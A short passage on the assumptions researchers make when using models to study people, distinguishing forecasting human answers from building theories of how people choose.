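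Researchers who use models to learn about people have to assume that the models resemble people in some way. To forecast people's answers, they need to assume only that the model gives similar answers, but to build a theory of how people choose, they must also assume that it reaches those answers by a similar procedure.
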